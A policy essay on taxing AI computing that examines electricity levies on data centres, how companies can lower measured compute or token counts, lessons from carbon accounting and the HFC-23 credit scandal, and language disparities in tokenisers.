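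Rep. Andrea Salinas's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, covers any facility above 1 megawatt that mainly contains equipment to process, store or transmit digital information. The text doesn't mention AI, so a bank's data centre would pay the same tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour as OpenAI's. The tax would apply to power from the grid and power generated on site (Office of Rep. Andrea Salinas, *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers*, 2026). Five federal funds, for purposes that include public land, housing and roads, would each receive an equal share of the revenue, about $352 million a year. The House referred the bill to three committees on 13 August, and it had gone no further by early September (FastDemocracy, 2026).

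Her projection of $1.76 billion a year is based on 176 billion kilowatt-hours of use, which seems to be an old figure. Fitzpatrick (2025), in *Data Center Energy Impacts and State Responses*, cites the same number as the Department of Energy's estimate for American data centres in 2023, up from 60 billion in 2016. That number includes sites too small to pay, but it leaves out all growth since 2023. If use kept growing at the 2016–2023 rate of about 17% a year, it would reach about 280 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026, which would raise the projection to $2.8 billion.

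Virginia's levy is slightly higher, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and runs from July 2026 to July 2028. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) is much more specific than Salinas's bill about who pays. Whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax, and the utility lists it separately on the bill. A data centre that generates its own power must pay the state directly each month and report its use each quarter to the environmental regulator, which checks the figures with the State Corporation Commission.

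Even with a metered levy, it can be unclear who ultimately pays. Many companies rent space in a shared data centre and don't have their own utility account. Donnellan (2026), in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*, expects landlords to review their contracts and the meters they use to split the building's power use between tenants. He also points out that the rate is the same for solar and gas power, and at times of low and high demand. A data centre saves about $96,000 a year if it cuts its load by a megawatt, but it saves nothing by shifting that load away from peak hours, which might do more for the grid.

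The state may keep at most $600 million a year, and it refunds anything above that in proportion to what each operator paid. Donnellan calculates that data centres would reach the cap at 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If they used twice as much, the refund would halve the effective rate to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour. Above the cap, the industry's total payment is fixed and kilowatt-hours determine only each operator's share, so an operator that saves power pays less and the others pay more.

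The cap is not yet a concern. *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026) reports that Virginia collected about $26 million for July and August, when it should have collected about $100 million. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, those sums correspond to 2.4 billion and 9.1 billion kilowatt-hours. *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (Kutner, 2026) reports that officials were still "optimistic" about reaching $600 million a year. The budget may have greatly overestimated data centres' taxable power use, or the state may not have received much of the tax they owed. Accurate meters would not prevent either problem, because someone still has to identify which meters belong to data centres.

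### How firms can lower the reading

A company facing a charge on computing has several ways to reduce it, and they don't affect all three readings alike.

| Change | Operations by formula | Chip-hours | Electricity | What really changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Same | Fewer | Less | Power needed for the same output |
| Smaller distilled model | Fewer | Fewer | Less | Computing and power needed for the task |
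| Splitting work between companies or sites | Same in total | Same in total | Same in total | Who is above a threshold |
| Moving work abroad | Fewer at home | Fewer at home | Less at home | Where the power is used |

Precision is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8 digits as with 16, so a provider can serve the same tokens in less time and with less power. The formula doesn't reflect this saving, because the number of multiplications and additions stays the same. The European Commission requires providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A company could still underreport by running its chips at 8 digits but using their 16-digit peak speed in the calculation. It would then report about half its operations, and an inspector with only the cloud bill wouldn't notice. A company might also switch to integer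 (whole-number) arithmetic and argue that it no longer performs floating-point operations. SB 53 rules that out by counting integer operations too, whereas the threshold in the EU Act mentions only floating-point ones.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. If the bookkeeping firm's provider replaces its model with a distilled one that has 10 billion active parameters, the same two million tokens take a tenth of the computing, and the provider's bill under a levy on computing falls by 90%. Lawmakers would want this response if the levy was meant to save electricity, but not if it was meant to slow the loss of bookkeeping jobs, because the firm would still automate the same amount of work.

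Distillation causes a different problem for training thresholds. The Commission leaves out the computing that trained the larger model, though it counts the computing used to generate private text for training the smaller one. A provider could therefore train a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, distil it into a smaller one with another 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and release only the smaller model, which would be below the EU threshold even though much of its ability came from a model above it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

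Splitting is pure relabelling, and it works only where a rule has a threshold. Under Salinas's bill, a site with a capacity of 1.01 megawatts that ran at full power would owe about $88,000 a year, while two sites of 0.9 megawatts would owe nothing. Few operators would redesign a building to save that amount. But Ord notes that companies can spread inference between locations much more easily than training, so a company already planning many small sites would have a reason to keep each below the threshold. Companies can divide training too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If three businesses each added 30%, the total would nearly double, but none would take on a provider's duties if officials compared each modification's compute with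 that of the original model.

### Moving computation abroad

Companies can also move inference abroad. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies may look for the places with the lowest electricity taxes, and the bookkeeping firm might not notice if a data centre in Canada processed its invoices. Leddy reports that analysts at the Tax Foundation, a research group, expect that ending full expensing for American data centres might also drive investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says blocking data centres might do the same, though he also predicts that companies will build them in America without all the present subsidies.

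At current rates, electricity levies seem too small to make many companies move their computing. Virginia's adds about 1.3 cents to an hour's use of the chip in the invoice example, or roughly 0.5% if the chip rents for $2.50 an hour. Donnellan also notes that data centre operators in Virginia reported about $1.94 billion in sales-tax benefits in fiscal 2025, more than three times the maximum the new tax can raise. The comparison is loose because the benefits are self-reported and vary with how much the operators build. A levy ten times as high would give companies a stronger reason to move, especially those that already have spare capacity abroad.

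Whether moving a data centre to escape an electricity levy counts as avoidance depends on the levy's purpose. If Virginia wants to relieve its power grid, the move serves that purpose by reducing demand. If Congress wants to compensate bookkeepers who lose work to AI, moving the chips abroad avoids the levy without reducing that loss. A rule could cover foreign computing by taxing it according to the customer's location, but no domestic utility would meter the electricity. Officials would have to rely on the provider's logs instead of a utility's readings, which would remove the main advantage of taxing electricity.

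### Cloud companies and chips as verifiers

Cloud companies could help, since they see some of what happens between the utility's meter and the provider's logs. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to require these companies to identify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks must identify account holders. Heim and other colleagues went further and proposed that cloud companies keep records, verify customers' statements and enforce rules.

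Ansari argues that the idea carries over to inference but becomes harder to apply. Training customers typically rent many chips for a long time, so there are few customers to identify. Inference arrives as a stream of small requests, many sent by other programs, and a user can spread a big job over many accounts. Checking individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than checking a training run. A cloud company wouldn't need to read requests to apply a levy on chip-hours, because its billing records already show who rented which chips and for how long. It would need to look further only if the rule treated inference differently from training, or AI differently from other work.

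The technology for closer checks largely exists. Of the twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference that Ansari examined, fifteen have a technical basis in commercial use. But this rating covers only whether the technology is available, not whether it would survive a determined cheat. When Ansari considered that separately, none of the methods was adequate against a capable state running its own models. A less powerful deployer might still lie about which model it is running, and under the formula a false parameter count changes the reading in direct proportion. Nor do cloud companies see anything of an open-weight model on a firm's own computer. (The ratings are largely Ansari's own judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.)

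Another difficulty is that the largest cloud companies also run their own AI services, so Google, for example, would be verifying itself. One response is to build a counter into each chip and have the chip sign the readings cryptographically, so that its owner can't edit them undetected. The counter could record how many operations took place but not what they were for, and it wouldn't cover chips already in use without one. An owner with physical access to the chip also has more chances to tamper with it than a customer who rents it remotely.

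Without such chips, an inspector can still check reported operations against electricity use. A site that draws 10 megawatts all year uses 87.6 million kilowatt-hours, enough to run the chip in the invoice example for 73 million hours. At peak speed, that gives a ceiling of 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Any higher total would be a mistake, while a lower one could be accurate, or the company could be hiding half its work by understating utilisation. If the operator installed chips that did twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour, the ceiling would double without any change in electricity use, so the inspector would need a current list of the chips in the building as well as the electricity bill.

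## How carbon accounting built a common unit

An inspector who checks reported computing operations against an electricity bill needs a rate for converting between operations and kilowatt-hours. Climate policy also depends on conversion rates. Carbon dioxide (CO<sub>2</sub>) from a boiler, methane from a cow and refrigerant from a leaking pipe differ in strength and in how long they stay in the air, but governments tax, trade and report them all in one unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO<sub>2</sub>e).

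### From activity to tonnes

The calculation for each source multiplies three numbers:

tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>e = activity × emission factor × global warming potential

Activity is something a business usually records anyway, such as fuel burned or cattle kept. The emission factor is the amount of gas that each unit of activity releases. The global warming potential (GWP) is the heat that a tonne of the gas traps over a chosen period, divided by the heat that a tonne of CO<sub>2</sub> traps over the same period. The GWP of CO<sub>2</sub> is always 1.

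Suppose a dairy farm's boiler burns natural gas with a heat content of 10,000 million British thermal units a year. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) gives a factor of 54 kilograms of CO<sub>2</sub> per million units, so the boiler emits 540 tonnes a year. The farm also has 200 cows, and each gives off about 100 kilograms of methane a year, or 20 tonnes for the herd. American officials estimate such emissions from the animals' region, age and diet rather than measuring them directly.

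Methane traps far more heat than CO<sub>2</sub>, but most of it breaks down within a couple of decades, so its GWP falls as the period gets longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, publishes the values. *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies and metrics* (2021), part of its latest full assessment, gives methane a GWP of 81.2 over 20 years, 27.9 over 100 years and 7.95 over 500. At a tax of $50 per tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>e, the boiler would cost the farm $27,000 whichever period the government chose. The herd would cost $81,200, $27,900 or $7,950.

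Physics determines how methane's effect fades, but governments have to choose the period over which to measure it. A short period gives priority to slowing warming over the next few decades, while a long one gives more weight to gases that will still be in the air a century from now. Most governments use 100 years, which Metcalf and Weisbach call "somewhat arbitrary". The choice affects national priorities as well as what farms pay. Methane made up about 8% of American emissions in 2006, using the 100-year value at the time, 21. With the 20-year value of 81.2, and the other gases' values unchanged, its share would have been about 25%.

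The values also change as the science does. Moving from 21 to 27.9 would raise the herd's tax bill by a third even if the herd stayed the same. The IPCC also now gives separate values for methane from different sources. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* lists 100-year values of 29.8 for leaks of fossil methane and 27.0 for methane from living sources such as cattle. Fossil methane has the higher value because it breaks down into CO<sub>2</sub> whose carbon had been underground.

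### Where to take the count

The boiler's emission factor is dependable enough that nobody needs to measure emissions at the chimney. Metcalf and Weisbach base their case for an "upstream" tax on this dependability. A given amount of fuel releases the same carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it, so a government can tax the fuel instead of the emissions. Who sends in the money also makes little difference to who ultimately bears the tax, because a refinery that pays it will add it to the price of petrol. The government can therefore collect the tax at whatever stage has the fewest payers.

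For oil, that stage is the refinery. When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote, the United States had 146 operating refineries and 247 million registered vehicles. It also had 1,438 coal mines and almost 450,000 gas wells, though 500 companies accounted for more than 93% of gas production. They estimated that a tax collected at fewer than 3,000 points would cover 80% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions, and that adding sources such as cement works and landfills would raise that to nearly 90%.

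A carbon tax collected upstream must exempt oil that ends up as asphalt and never burns, or refund the tax on it. Refineries also swap stock with one another, and taxing each swap would tax the same barrel twice. A levy on AI revenue can also tax the same work repeatedly.

The last tenth of emissions is much harder to tax. Nitrous oxide emissions from farm soil depend on soil texture, irrigation and ploughing, so officials would have to tax a proxy such as fertiliser, at a rate that could be right only on average. Farmers might then switch to manure, which also releases nitrous oxide. Metcalf and Weisbach would add a source to the tax base only if the benefit covered the cost of counting its emissions.

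### One tonne in six reports

Companies that report their emissions voluntarily, and many that must, follow the GHG Protocol, a standard first published in 2001 by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. It divides emissions into three categories. Scope 1 covers emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vans. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the company's supply chain and among its customers.

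Suppose the data centre that processes the bookkeeping firm's invoices runs on power from a gas-fired station. A tonne of CO<sub>2</sub> from that station appears in six reports. It is Scope 1 for the power company and Scope 2 for the cloud company, and would normally be Scope 3 for the AI provider that rents the machines, the bookkeeping firm, the firm's client and the company that sold the gas.

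This overlap is deliberate, since each of the six companies can help reduce that tonne. The power company could change its fuel, the cloud company could buy more efficient chips, and the bookkeeping firm could choose another provider. The overlap does harm only when the reports are added together, as they would be under a tax on all three scopes. At $50 a tonne, the six companies would pay $300 for one tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>, and they could lower the total by merging. A carbon tax therefore has to apply at only one point in the chain.

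Scope 2 also shows how a reported figure can fall while the activity stays the same. Under the protocol's 2015 guidance, companies with access to renewable energy contracts report two emissions figures. The first uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the second uses the contracts and certificates the company has bought. A data centre that buys enough wind certificates can report zero for the second figure while drawing the same amount of power from the same grid. A report can include both figures, but lawmakers would have to choose one as the basis for a tax.

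### Making accurate measurement pay

For most industry, the European Union regulates emissions at the sites that produce them rather than upstream, at fuel suppliers. Its emissions trading system requires thousands of power stations and factories to hand over one allowance for every tonne they emit, so the EU needs reliable figures from every site. Its monitoring rules set tiers of accuracy. For the amount of an ordinary commercial fuel burned, the lowest tier allows an uncertainty of 7.5% and the highest 1.5%. For emission factors, a low tier allows sites to use a published standard value, while the highest requires them to send fuel samples to a laboratory.

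Sites that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year generally have to use the highest tier for their main fuels. They can use a lower one if they show that the improvement would cost more than it is worth, based on the number of tonnes in doubt. For a power station that emits a million tonnes, cutting the uncertainty from 2.5% to 1.5% removes doubt about 10,000 tonnes. At €80 a tonne, that is worth €800,000 a year. For a factory that emits 20,000 tonnes, the same improvement is worth €16,000. A better meter that cost €100,000 a year would therefore make sense only at the power station. The EU allows a 30% margin for training compute, which is very loose by comparison.

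European inspectors have less power over a steel mill abroad than over one in Europe. The EU's carbon border levy charges importers of steel, cement and several other goods for the emissions from making them. An importer can use verified figures from the producer or accept a default value. The defaults start from average emissions for the product in the exporting country and add a mark-up. Under the values adopted in late 2025, the mark-up for most goods is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. Importers whose suppliers emit less than the default have a reason to ask them for verified figures.

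Metcalf and Weisbach had proposed a similar system, with a presumed tax based on average emissions and a right for each firm to prove that it deserved a lower one. An average is a weak default because firms that emit more than the average pay less if they don't report. Suppose a country has three steel mills of equal size that emit 1.5, 2.0 and 3.1 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> per tonne of steel, an average of 2.2. The two cleaner mills would submit their figures, while the dirtiest would not and would be taxed on 2.2. A 30% mark-up raises the default to about 2.9, which is still less than the dirtiest mill emits. Only a default above 3.1 would give that mill a reason to measure its emissions, but a default that high would overcharge any clean producer too small to afford a verifier.

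### The HFC-23 credits

The common unit failed worst when governments paid for reductions instead of charging for emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued credits to projects in developing countries, one for each tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>e they avoided. Polluters in richer countries bought the credits to meet their own obligations.

Some of the most profitable projects were at factories that made HCFC-22, a gas used in air conditioners and as a raw material for plastics. Making it also produces a small amount of HFC-23, a waste gas that the scheme assigned a GWP of 11,700. A factory that burned one tonne of HFC-23 instead of releasing it therefore earned 11,700 credits. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) estimates that the burning equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run.

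A factory that made 20,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, and HFC-23 waste equal to 3% of that, would have 600 tonnes of HFC-23 to burn. Burning it would earn the factory about 7 million credits a year, or $70 million at $10 each. The CDM Meth Panel, the experts who reviewed the scheme's methods, wrote in *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* that the credits could be worth more than the HCFC-22 itself. By mid-2010, projects that burned HFC-23 had received 52% of all the credits issued. Every eligible factory joined, even though China took 65% of the revenue in tax.

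At those prices, a factory could gain by producing more waste to burn. The regulators had anticipated this and set two caps. A factory could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004. Its creditable waste rate was its lowest annual rate from those years or 3%, whichever was lower. Factories without records got a rate of 1.5%, about half the historical average, so this scheme had a punitive default too. But Munnings and colleagues point out that the CDM announced the HFC-23 programme in 2003, which gave managers at least a year to raise their own baselines.

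Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found from registered projects' data that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits, and that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a formal request to change the rules, gives details by plant from 163 monitoring reports. Waste rates varied widely before the scheme, but once credits were available, most factories ran at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual cap, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. The Meth Panel counted twelve factories that stopped production at the cap.

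The strongest evidence came from two factories that used up their allowance early and then ran for a whole reporting period in which they could not earn credits. Both produced waste at a much lower rate during that period. The factory in Changshu, China, averaged 1.1% over five months, compared with its lowest annual rate of 1.64% before the scheme. Two factories are a small sample, and the Meth Panel noted that waste rates also depend on how hard a plant is running and how old its catalyst is. But Changshu's output was in its normal range during those months, and its waste rate rose again when credits resumed.

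The CDM's board suspended the method in 2010. CDM Watch (2011), a campaign group, said the new version would have a cap of either 1% or 1.4%. The board announced the revised method in November 2011 (*CDM EB 65 Press Highlights*, 2011), and Munnings and colleagues give its rate as 1%. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2011), another campaign group, calculated that this cut the permitted credits by two-thirds.

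Since no factory had achieved a rate as low as 1%, extra waste no longer earned extra credits. Factories still had an incentive to make HCFC-22, however. The factory in the example would still have earned $23 million a year, but only by producing up to its cap. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) gave this incentive as one reason for barring HFC-23 credits from the EU's trading system from 2013.

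Calel (2011), in a reply to Schneider also called *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argued that a lower rate did not solve the underlying problem. Once a factory is producing, the board can either issue credits and have the gas burned, or refuse, in which case the factory releases it. Issuing credits is better for the climate, so a threat to refuse is not credible, and the owner knows this before deciding to produce. Calel wanted the board to bind itself in advance, or a fund to pay for the reductions directly. The argument is strongest for existing factories, because the CDM had committed itself to excluding new ones. Eventually the EU, a buyer, refused the credits.

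The total damage is uncertain. Munnings and colleagues examined twelve projects between 2006 and 2013 and found that undeserved credits were nearly matched by reductions that earned no credits, because the baselines stayed fixed while the industry grew. On that estimate, the projects had little net effect on emissions, but the result depends on what the factories would have emitted without the scheme, which nobody could observe. The projections used in the study for developing countries as a whole range from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes of HFC-23 over twelve years.

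Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* describes a starker case from a sister scheme in Russia, where one plant's waste rate for another greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from 2% to 16.9% after the plant began claiming credits.

### What AI rules could borrow

A levy on AI could also be collected upstream, because millions of users reach the chips through a few large providers and cloud companies, which already keep the records. The use of open-weight models on firms' own machines would be scattered and hard to meter, like emissions from farm soil, and is perhaps best left out until it makes up enough of total use to justify the cost.

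Punitive defaults might work better for AI than for steel. If a provider submitted no audited token log, the tax office could assume that its chips had run at full speed all year and charge the provider for the most tokens they could have produced. The true count could not exceed that maximum, so every provider would gain by submitting a log, as long as officials had an accurate list of its chips.

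Published factors would help too, for example as norm rates that put tokens from different tokenisers on one scale. They need not be perfect. The CDM kept using 11,700 for HFC-23 after scientists had raised their estimate to 14,800, but every factory had to use the same number. A government would still have to decide how often to revise the factors, since each revision would immediately change tax bills.

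The HFC-23 case is a warning against paying AI companies for reductions measured against their own past figures. Suppose a government offered providers $1 for every million tokens they cut from their 2026 total. A provider could let its models reason for longer than necessary in 2026, shorten the reasoning in 2027 and collect the money while doing just as much work for its customers. A grant to employers for each job they "saved" from automation would have the same flaw, because the employer would say which jobs had been at risk. An ordinary levy on tokens would not give anyone a reason to produce useless ones.

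Carbon and tokens differ most in the harm they cause. CO<sub>2</sub> mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, and a single price suits every tonne. The harm from a million tokens depends on their use, so a single charge on them can only be Diamond's weighted average. A GWP for tokens would have to assign a different weight to each use. Scientists can measure how much heat methane traps and how long it lasts, which leaves politicians to choose the period, but nearly the whole weight for tokens would be a matter of judgement. A laboratory can also identify methane in a sample of air, whereas officials can't tell from a token count what the text was for and would often have to accept the user's description.

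Another advantage of carbon accounting is that scientists can check the total against measurements of the atmosphere. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises governments on the treaty that controls HFC-23 and similar gases. According to TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), countries reported releasing 1,003 tonnes of HFC-23 as a by-product in 2024. Other known sources bring the total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes, but atmospheric measurements imply about 14,000. Governments can't tell from the measurements who released the rest, but they can tell that most of the emissions are missing from the reports. Unreported tokens leave no such trace, and a data centre's electricity bill can only show the maximum number it could have processed.

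## Tokens

Two complete and accurate token logs may still not be comparable, because each provider's tokeniser splits text differently. Developers usually build a tokeniser from a large sample of writing, stored as bytes. A program finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, joins them into one new piece, and repeats this until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 pieces. If most of the sample is English, a common word like "invoice" ends up as a single token. The Hindi word for invoice, चालान, appears less often in such a sample. It also takes more joins to become a single token, because the standard encoding uses three bytes for each of its five characters, and a tokeniser that had joined none of those bytes would count 15 tokens.

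### One text, many counts

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares public tokenisers on the same sentences in English and in Indian languages. The last three columns of this table show how many tokens each language uses for every English token. Hinglish is a mixture of Hindi and English, usually written in Latin letters.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Hindi | Marathi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
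| GPT-4 | 100,277 | 4.78 | 5.04 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,665 | 4.43 | 4.61 | 1.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | 2.81 | 3.00 | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 131,072 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.33 |

If every token costs the same, a Hindi speaker using GPT-4's tokeniser pays almost five times as much as an English speaker for the same content, and a per-token levy would also be almost five times as high. OpenAI has since moved to another tokeniser, and the Mistral-Nemo figures show how far a better vocabulary can narrow the gap. A larger vocabulary isn't enough by itself, since Qwen2.5 has the largest of the four and a Hindi ratio nearly as high as GPT-4's.

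These ratios can make a tokeniser that is poor at English look better than it is. Suppose one tokeniser needs 100 tokens for an English passage and 200 for the Hindi version, and a second needs 150 and 240. The second has the lower ratio, 1.6 against 2, but it needs more tokens in both languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* therefore also measures every tokeniser against a single English count, from GPT-4o. A tax office could convert counts in the same way, but only for tokenisers it can run. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have no public tokeniser, so the paper's comparison excludes them.

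Token counts depend on wording even when the tokeniser stays the same. *Inherited Weights* (2026) counts tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Two Brazilian Portuguese translations had 1.22 and 1.15 times as many tokens as the English, a difference of about 6% due only to the translators' choices. A low count can also mean that the tokeniser has lost part of the text. The tokeniser of a model called Tucano replaces up to half of a text in some non-Latin scripts with a marker meaning "unknown", which lowers the count.

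In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), Ahia, Kumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's paid service in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more and got worse results. Petrov and colleagues found the same year that token costs varied by a factor of 2 to 15 across languages, according to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026). *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), citing the same work, notes that charging by the character instead does not remove the disparity, because languages also differ in how many characters they need. Charging by the byte would be worse for Hindi, which uses three bytes per character.

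A government could name one public tokeniser and require every provider to count with it. An invoice that came to 900 tokens on one service and 1,100 on another would then have a single official count. The same content would still take more tokens in some languages than in others, and correcting for this would need a separate factor for each language. Officials would then have to know which language each text was in, and a provider could lower its corrected count by classifying English text as Hindi.

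Without a reference tokeniser, a provider could legitimately lower its token count by adopting a recent design whose tokens can span several words. A stock phrase such as "please find attached" might then count as one token.

### What appears on the bill

Providers that sell by the token usually set one price for input, which the model reads, and a higher one for output, which it writes. The model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another, so output uses the chips for longer. Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and whose intermediate results it has kept, such as the instructions an agent resends at every step. It typically costs a small fraction of the normal input price. Providers generally bill reasoning tokens as output, even if the customer never sees them.

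Suppose the bookkeeping firm's two million tokens divide as follows, at illustrative prices. The last column shows a levy of 50 cents per million tokens.

| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Charge | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 500,000 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Cached input | 1,200,000 | $0.20 | $0.24 | $0.60 |
| Visible output | 100,000 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Reasoning | 200,000 | $10.00 | $2.00 | $0.10 |
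| Total | 2,000,000 | | $4.24 | $1.00 |

Cached tokens account for 6% of the bill and 60% of the levy, although the provider does little computing to reuse them. Reasoning tokens account for 47% of the bill and 10% of the levy. A rule could exempt cached tokens or set a separate rate for each kind of token, but the provider decides what to cache and keeps the log of what was cached.

### Misreported counts

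A provider that charges by the token can gain by overstating the count. If the model writes "bookkeeping" as two tokens, "book" and "keeping", the provider could bill for three, "book", "keep" and "ing", and the customer would see the same word.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test for whether a provider overstates its token counts. An independent auditor with access to the model estimates the average number of tokens the model uses to write a given text and compares it with the number the provider reports. The test needs many answers because a model can split the same text into tokens in different ways, so padding shows up only as a gap from the expected average over many answers. In experiments with several model families and ways of cheating, the auditor reliably flagged dishonest providers after about 70 queries, and the method gives honest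 providers a high probability of passing.

That access is hard to get. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token Inflation* that providers hide the model, the tokeniser and how they run them, to protect trade secrets and users' privacy and to make the model's safeguards harder to get around. An auditor can then examine only evidence that the provider supplies, so the audit can only check whether the provider's reports agree with one another. The researchers studied three recent audit systems and showed that a provider with ordinary commercial resources could still inflate its bills. They conclude that the evidence has to come from something the provider doesn't control. Sealed hardware could sign a record of what it ran, a cryptographic proof could accompany each answer, or an outside party could run the job again.

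Most of this research is about providers that overcharge customers, whereas a provider facing a per-unit levy would want to report a lower number to the tax office. If the law required the same count for customer invoices and tax, a provider that hid a million output tokens would save 50 cents in levy but lose $10 in sales at the prices above. This would not deter underreporting for flat subscriptions and free services, where the provider loses nothing by understating the total.

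An audit by test queries would also verify only part of a tax bill. It can show that the provider counts the tokens in each answer correctly, but the levy depends on how many answers the provider served in the whole year, which no number of test queries can establish. A tax office would need logs from someone other than the provider to check the annual total.

### A surcharge with three kinds of audit

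*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes getting those logs from cloud companies. Under its token tax, providers would owe a percentage of what they charge for tokens, collected at the point of sale. Business use and providers below a revenue threshold would be exempt, and the tax revenue would go to the country where the customer is.

The cloud company that runs the provider's model would calculate the tax. It would first try a black-box audit, which checks the token count using usage records and the model's answers, without access to the model itself. If that failed, it would charge a norm rate, a standard amount for each type of model based on the average number of tokens in a run. As a last resort, the provider would have to undergo a white-box audit and show a third party how the model generated its answers. Irwin and colleagues would apply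 the same duties to a cloud company that is also the AI provider, though it would then be auditing itself.

They concede that black-box audits and norm rates are both unsolved problems, so for now a government would have to start with white-box audits, the last resort in the proposed process. Providers are likely to resist these audits most because they expose trade secrets. Yet the proposal's comparison of possible taxes gives the token tax a "high" rating for auditability, the same as the corporation tax. That rating seems to describe the tax they hope researchers will make possible. For open-weight models on firms' own machines, the proposal is only a research programme on chip registries and monitoring built into hardware.

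The most original part of the scheme is its norm rates. A commission would keep a database of average token use by model and language, and would apply the average when a provider reported suspiciously little. Norway similarly sets official oil prices for tax purposes, so that a company can't cut its tax by selling cheaply to its own subsidiary. But an average is a weak default, as it was for steel mills, because it favours providers with above-average use. If the norm for a model were 20,000 tokens a run, a provider whose agents used 200,000 would owe less tax if it failed the first audit. The commission would also have to define a run. An agent could match 400 invoices in one run or in 400, and under a flat charge per run, 400 runs would cost 400 times as much.

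Differences between languages would make the database larger still. With a 10% surcharge and equal token prices, content that incurs $1 of tax in English would incur $4.78 in Hindi under GPT-4's tokeniser. Equalising the tax would require a Hindi rate of about 2.1% under that tokeniser and 5.6% under Mistral-Nemo's, and every other pair of language and tokeniser would need its own rate. Irwin and colleagues want separate rates for languages but worry less about differences between tokenisers, because they expect the tax to encourage providers to use fewer tokens and so less energy.

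That expectation doesn't fit a percentage surcharge. A provider that halves its token count and doubles its price per token bills the same amount and owes the same tax. A tax office collecting 10% of a bill needs to know the amount billed, which an ordinary accountant can check. The number of tokens matters only where a customer pays one price for tokens and other things, or pays nothing, or where rates differ by model or language. Much of the system for counting tokens would be more useful for a per-unit levy, which Irwin and colleagues do not propose.

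### When computing gets cheaper

The same mismatch affects their main argument against taxing computing operations. Suppose a provider halves the FLOP its model needs to write the same 1,000 tokens of code for a website. A tax on FLOP falls by half, although the website displaces as much human work as before. They argue that the token tax stays the same and so follows the displaced work more closely.

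This holds for a per-unit levy, but it holds for a 10% surcharge only if the price also stays the same. If the provider charged $10 per million tokens and competition makes it pass on the whole saving, the price might fall to $5 and the tax from $1 to 50 cents, just as a tax on FLOP would fall. If the provider faces little competition and keeps its price, the tax doesn't change. The tax due under a percentage surcharge therefore depends on how competitive the AI market is, which isn't necessarily related to how many web developers lose work.

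Even a per-unit levy stays the same only because the example fixes the number of tokens. A newer model might write a shorter program for the same website, or reason for 5,000 tokens before writing it. The extra reasoning would also raise the FLOP count, so tokens have no advantage over FLOP in that case.

The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a per-unit levy of less than 50 cents per million tokens. For tokens that sell for $5 per million, that is less than 10% of the price. If the price fell to 50 cents, the same levy could be close to 100%. A government could lower the levy as prices fell, but lowering it in proportion to prices would effectively make it a percentage levy.

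Token prices also differ widely at any one time. In the bookkeeping firm's bill, a levy at Cuban's ceiling would add 5% to the price of output and 250% to the price of cached input. It would also raise prices proportionally more for small, cheap models. If a large model costs $5 per million tokens and a small one costs 50 cents, the large one is ten times as expensive before the levy. With 50 cents added to both, it is five and a half times as expensive. This would shift some demand towards the large model, which uses more computing per token, a drawback if the government also wants to save electricity.

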